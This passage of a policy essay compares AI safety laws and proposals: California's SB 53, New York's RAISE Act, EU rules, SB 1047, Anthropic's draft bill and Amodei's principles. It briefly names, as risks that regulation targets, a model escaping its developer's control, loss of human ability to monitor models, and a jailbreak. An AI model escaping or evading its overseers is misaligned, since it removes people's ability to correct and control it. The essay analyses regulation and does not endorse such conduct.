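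Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the same problem about Amodei's proposals. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed how to slow it down. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Mowshowitz).

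### What the laws require

A law can state a limit itself, make each company state one, or merely require each company to disclose what it does. The table compares two American state laws, the European rules and a failed California bill.

| Law | Harm it covers | Who sets the threshold | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The company, which must publish it | None |
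| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | The company, which must publish it | None |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | "Systemic risk", with no figure | The company, under conditions in the code | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | The courts, by interpreting "unreasonable risk" | A ban on release, enforceable in court |

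SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion define the harm the framework has to address. The law sets no limit on how likely that harm may be, so a company could choose a very permissive threshold and still comply.

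SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable by letting California fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. But the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons, and the fine is far smaller than the value of a major release. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the state can enforce. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and so has one submission for the law and another "for real".

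New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois has since enacted its own safeguards in SB 315.

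The European code of practice for general-purpose AI requires each company that signs it to set a limit on risk, but lets the company choose the level. The company must define in advance what risks it will accept, normally through measurable tiers of model ability. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can already do, and the company must leave a safety margin. It must also commit to going ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable by these criteria.

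Companies don't have to sign the code, but they do have to comply with the AI Act it is based on. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission could therefore reject a company's risk threshold after the fact, even though it hasn't published one of its own.

SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. This wording contains no number either, but American courts have long experience with it. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a person is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden would have been less than the probability of the harm times its size. If the precaution is withholding a model, the burden is the lost benefit B, and the test becomes B < pH,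 which is the same as the break-even condition.

An "unreasonable risk" standard lets a court weigh benefits and can adapt as evidence improves. But a company might find out only in court whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe was reasonable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason, objecting that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether people would use them in high-risk settings.

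### Federal tests without a published standard

The federal government has no law comparable to these. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. He signed a replacement on 2 June 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026).

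The order invites companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it. According to the accountancy firm EY, several leading developers had already signed voluntary early-access agreements on 5 May with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing body within the Commerce Department.

Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it is still confidential, so outsiders don't know what standard a model has to meet. Neither side has to publish the results or say whether a company took part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers found anything or what would have happened if they had.

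Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to stop a model, Claude Fable 5, without publishing its reasoning. Federal officials can therefore block a release in some circumstances without stating a threshold. California can't block a release, though it does require companies to state their thresholds.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, doesn't fill this gap. It commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) notes that although Trump called it "morally binding", it relies largely on the companies to police themselves.

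### Why the public should have a say

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable. Testing how much a model helps a novice virologist can't settle whether faster drug discovery justifies a 0.1% chance of an epidemic. That is a judgement about what people should have to endure, and most of those at risk have never agreed to anything with the developer, while many don't use its products.

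A coalition of American groups made a similar demand in a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The signatories range from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. They also want mandatory independent audits, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

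The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* found general agreement that several stakeholders should set thresholds, rather than companies or governments alone. Participants also thought that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them. Most wanted a company to tell the public when a model exceeds one. The researchers invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network at the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, and 166 took part. They answered in autumn 2024, before any company had withheld a model like Mythos, so their views may have changed.

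These positions are compatible if different bodies do different parts of the work. Only choosing the acceptable risk needs a public mandate, so a regulator could do that after consulting the public. The developer could supply evidence about its model, and independent evaluators could check that evidence.

A limit isn't legitimate just because a government set it, though. People can't object to a standard they have never seen, so the confidential federal framework has much the same defect as a company's private judgement. A national regulator also represents only its own country, while an epidemic started with the help of an American model would spread to others.

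### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been promoting its own bill before Amodei's November essay, and Politico obtained the confidential draft in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill covers only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and let registered outside evaluators review them regularly.

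Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would still have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

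TechSpot joked that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently aren't a problem. The same joke could be made about any limit, and these figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The word "imminent" is more restrictive than the figures. A biological weapon can take years to develop, so a model could substantially help somebody make one without posing an imminent danger when it is released.

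The draft bill would also place the burden of proof on the government. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as over its CB-1 threshold because it can't show that comparable models are below it. The same evidence would probably not convince a judge who needed proof of an imminent danger. The government would therefore need stronger evidence to intervene than Anthropic already requires to decide on safeguards. The difference is partly justified because adding safeguards is a much smaller burden than halting a model, but a government that had to wait for such proof could seldom act in time.

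Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that companies might pay their own evaluators. The draft bill would forbid tying that pay to the results, which helps, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again may still hesitate to report bad news. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluator and charging the company for the work.

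### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's essay goes further than the draft. Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese outlet, sets out his five principles for a law on companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment** when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before general release. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits** by the government or by organisations it licenses. Officials could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to society.
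- **Embedded evaluators** with access close to an employee's.
- **A waiting period** of about 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve its successors. The regulator could extend it.
- **Safety standards that rise with ability.** Officials could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of ability without meeting the matching standard.

The last principle turns the "if-then" rule of the companies' frameworks into law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use to improve their models, but preferred thresholds tied to safeguards and wants the regulator to set those thresholds. He compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

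He also changed his position on state laws. The October draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. According to UA.News, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists then publicly promised to revise the draft. In November he wrote that a federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

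Amodei gives no figure for an "unacceptable" risk. An agency would have to choose one, or choose capability thresholds that imply one. Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the required tests and reports would constrain companies much. The major labs already test their models, and he doesn't see how to specify a risk report in a way that would stop a reluctant company from gaming it. The power to block a model partly addresses this concern, provided the agency can reject a poor report without first proving that the model is dangerous.

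A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become.

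The statement is vague about how society would do so. UA.News points out that OpenAI didn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI proposed perplexity as the measure, but its chief scientist acknowledged that labs calculate it in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. A regulator could impose a common method, but an informal agreement between rivals might not produce one.

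### Would the leading companies capture the regulator?

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape their own regulation to serve their interests, for example by making entry too expensive for smaller rivals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing this through fear-mongering. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, according to UA.News. He thinks real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the AI debate is open and the public is wary of the industry.

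The draft bill is evidence for both sides. It would exempt small companies, which suggests that it isn't meant to keep them out of the market. But Anthropic had circulated it privately, which weakens Tabarrok's point, and the clauses that served Anthropic best limited the government's power. The danger may therefore be that companies will get a law that is too weak. Either kind of capture would be harder if the thresholds were published and the companies didn't choose the evaluators.

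If the companies' influence is the problem, leaving the decision with them isn't a solution, because they then have all of it.

### Would a regulator sacrifice too many benefits?

Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the June order because, CBS News reports, he didn't want the government to slow innovation. In the earlier example, release brings $2 billion of benefits evenly over two years, so a review that delays it by 30 days costs about $82 million. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by about 1 in 12,000. For a model that carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, that means removing less than a hundredth of the risk.

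An indefinite block could cost the whole $2 billion, and officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster they allowed, but few people would notice if their caution kept a drug from being discovered. The Fable 5 order led Anthropic to cut off every customer over a jailbreak the company considered trivial, which suggests that this worry has some basis.

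This is a good argument for deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal. Senators were discussing some of this in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan under which the government could block certain models and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Under one version, the commerce secretary could require them to prove they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That would place more of the burden on the developer than Anthropic's draft does. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

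### Would China overtake the United States?

According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Trump has also cited the risk that China will close the gap as a reason for lighter rules. If the American lead is six to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, a 30-day review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of it. The actual loss would be smaller, because the developer can keep using the model for research during the review.

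The objection is stronger against rules on training. If a 60-day waiting period held up all progress and applied to three models in a year, it would use up a six-month lead. Amodei's version exempts safety and security work, so it would hold up less, but it would still shorten the lead.

He wants to protect the lead in other ways, by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and acting against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. These measures would also hurt Anthropic's competitors, so he has an interest in supporting them. But the administration has not made full use of them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped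 by then and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments. It is hard for the administration to argue that a month of testing would endanger the lead while it licenses sales on that scale.

Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Their main fear is loss of control, and such a ban would do little about a less capable model that could help a terrorist.

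Congress may reconsider all of this in 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill that would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and 11 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a law that lets officials block a model would need substantial Republican support.
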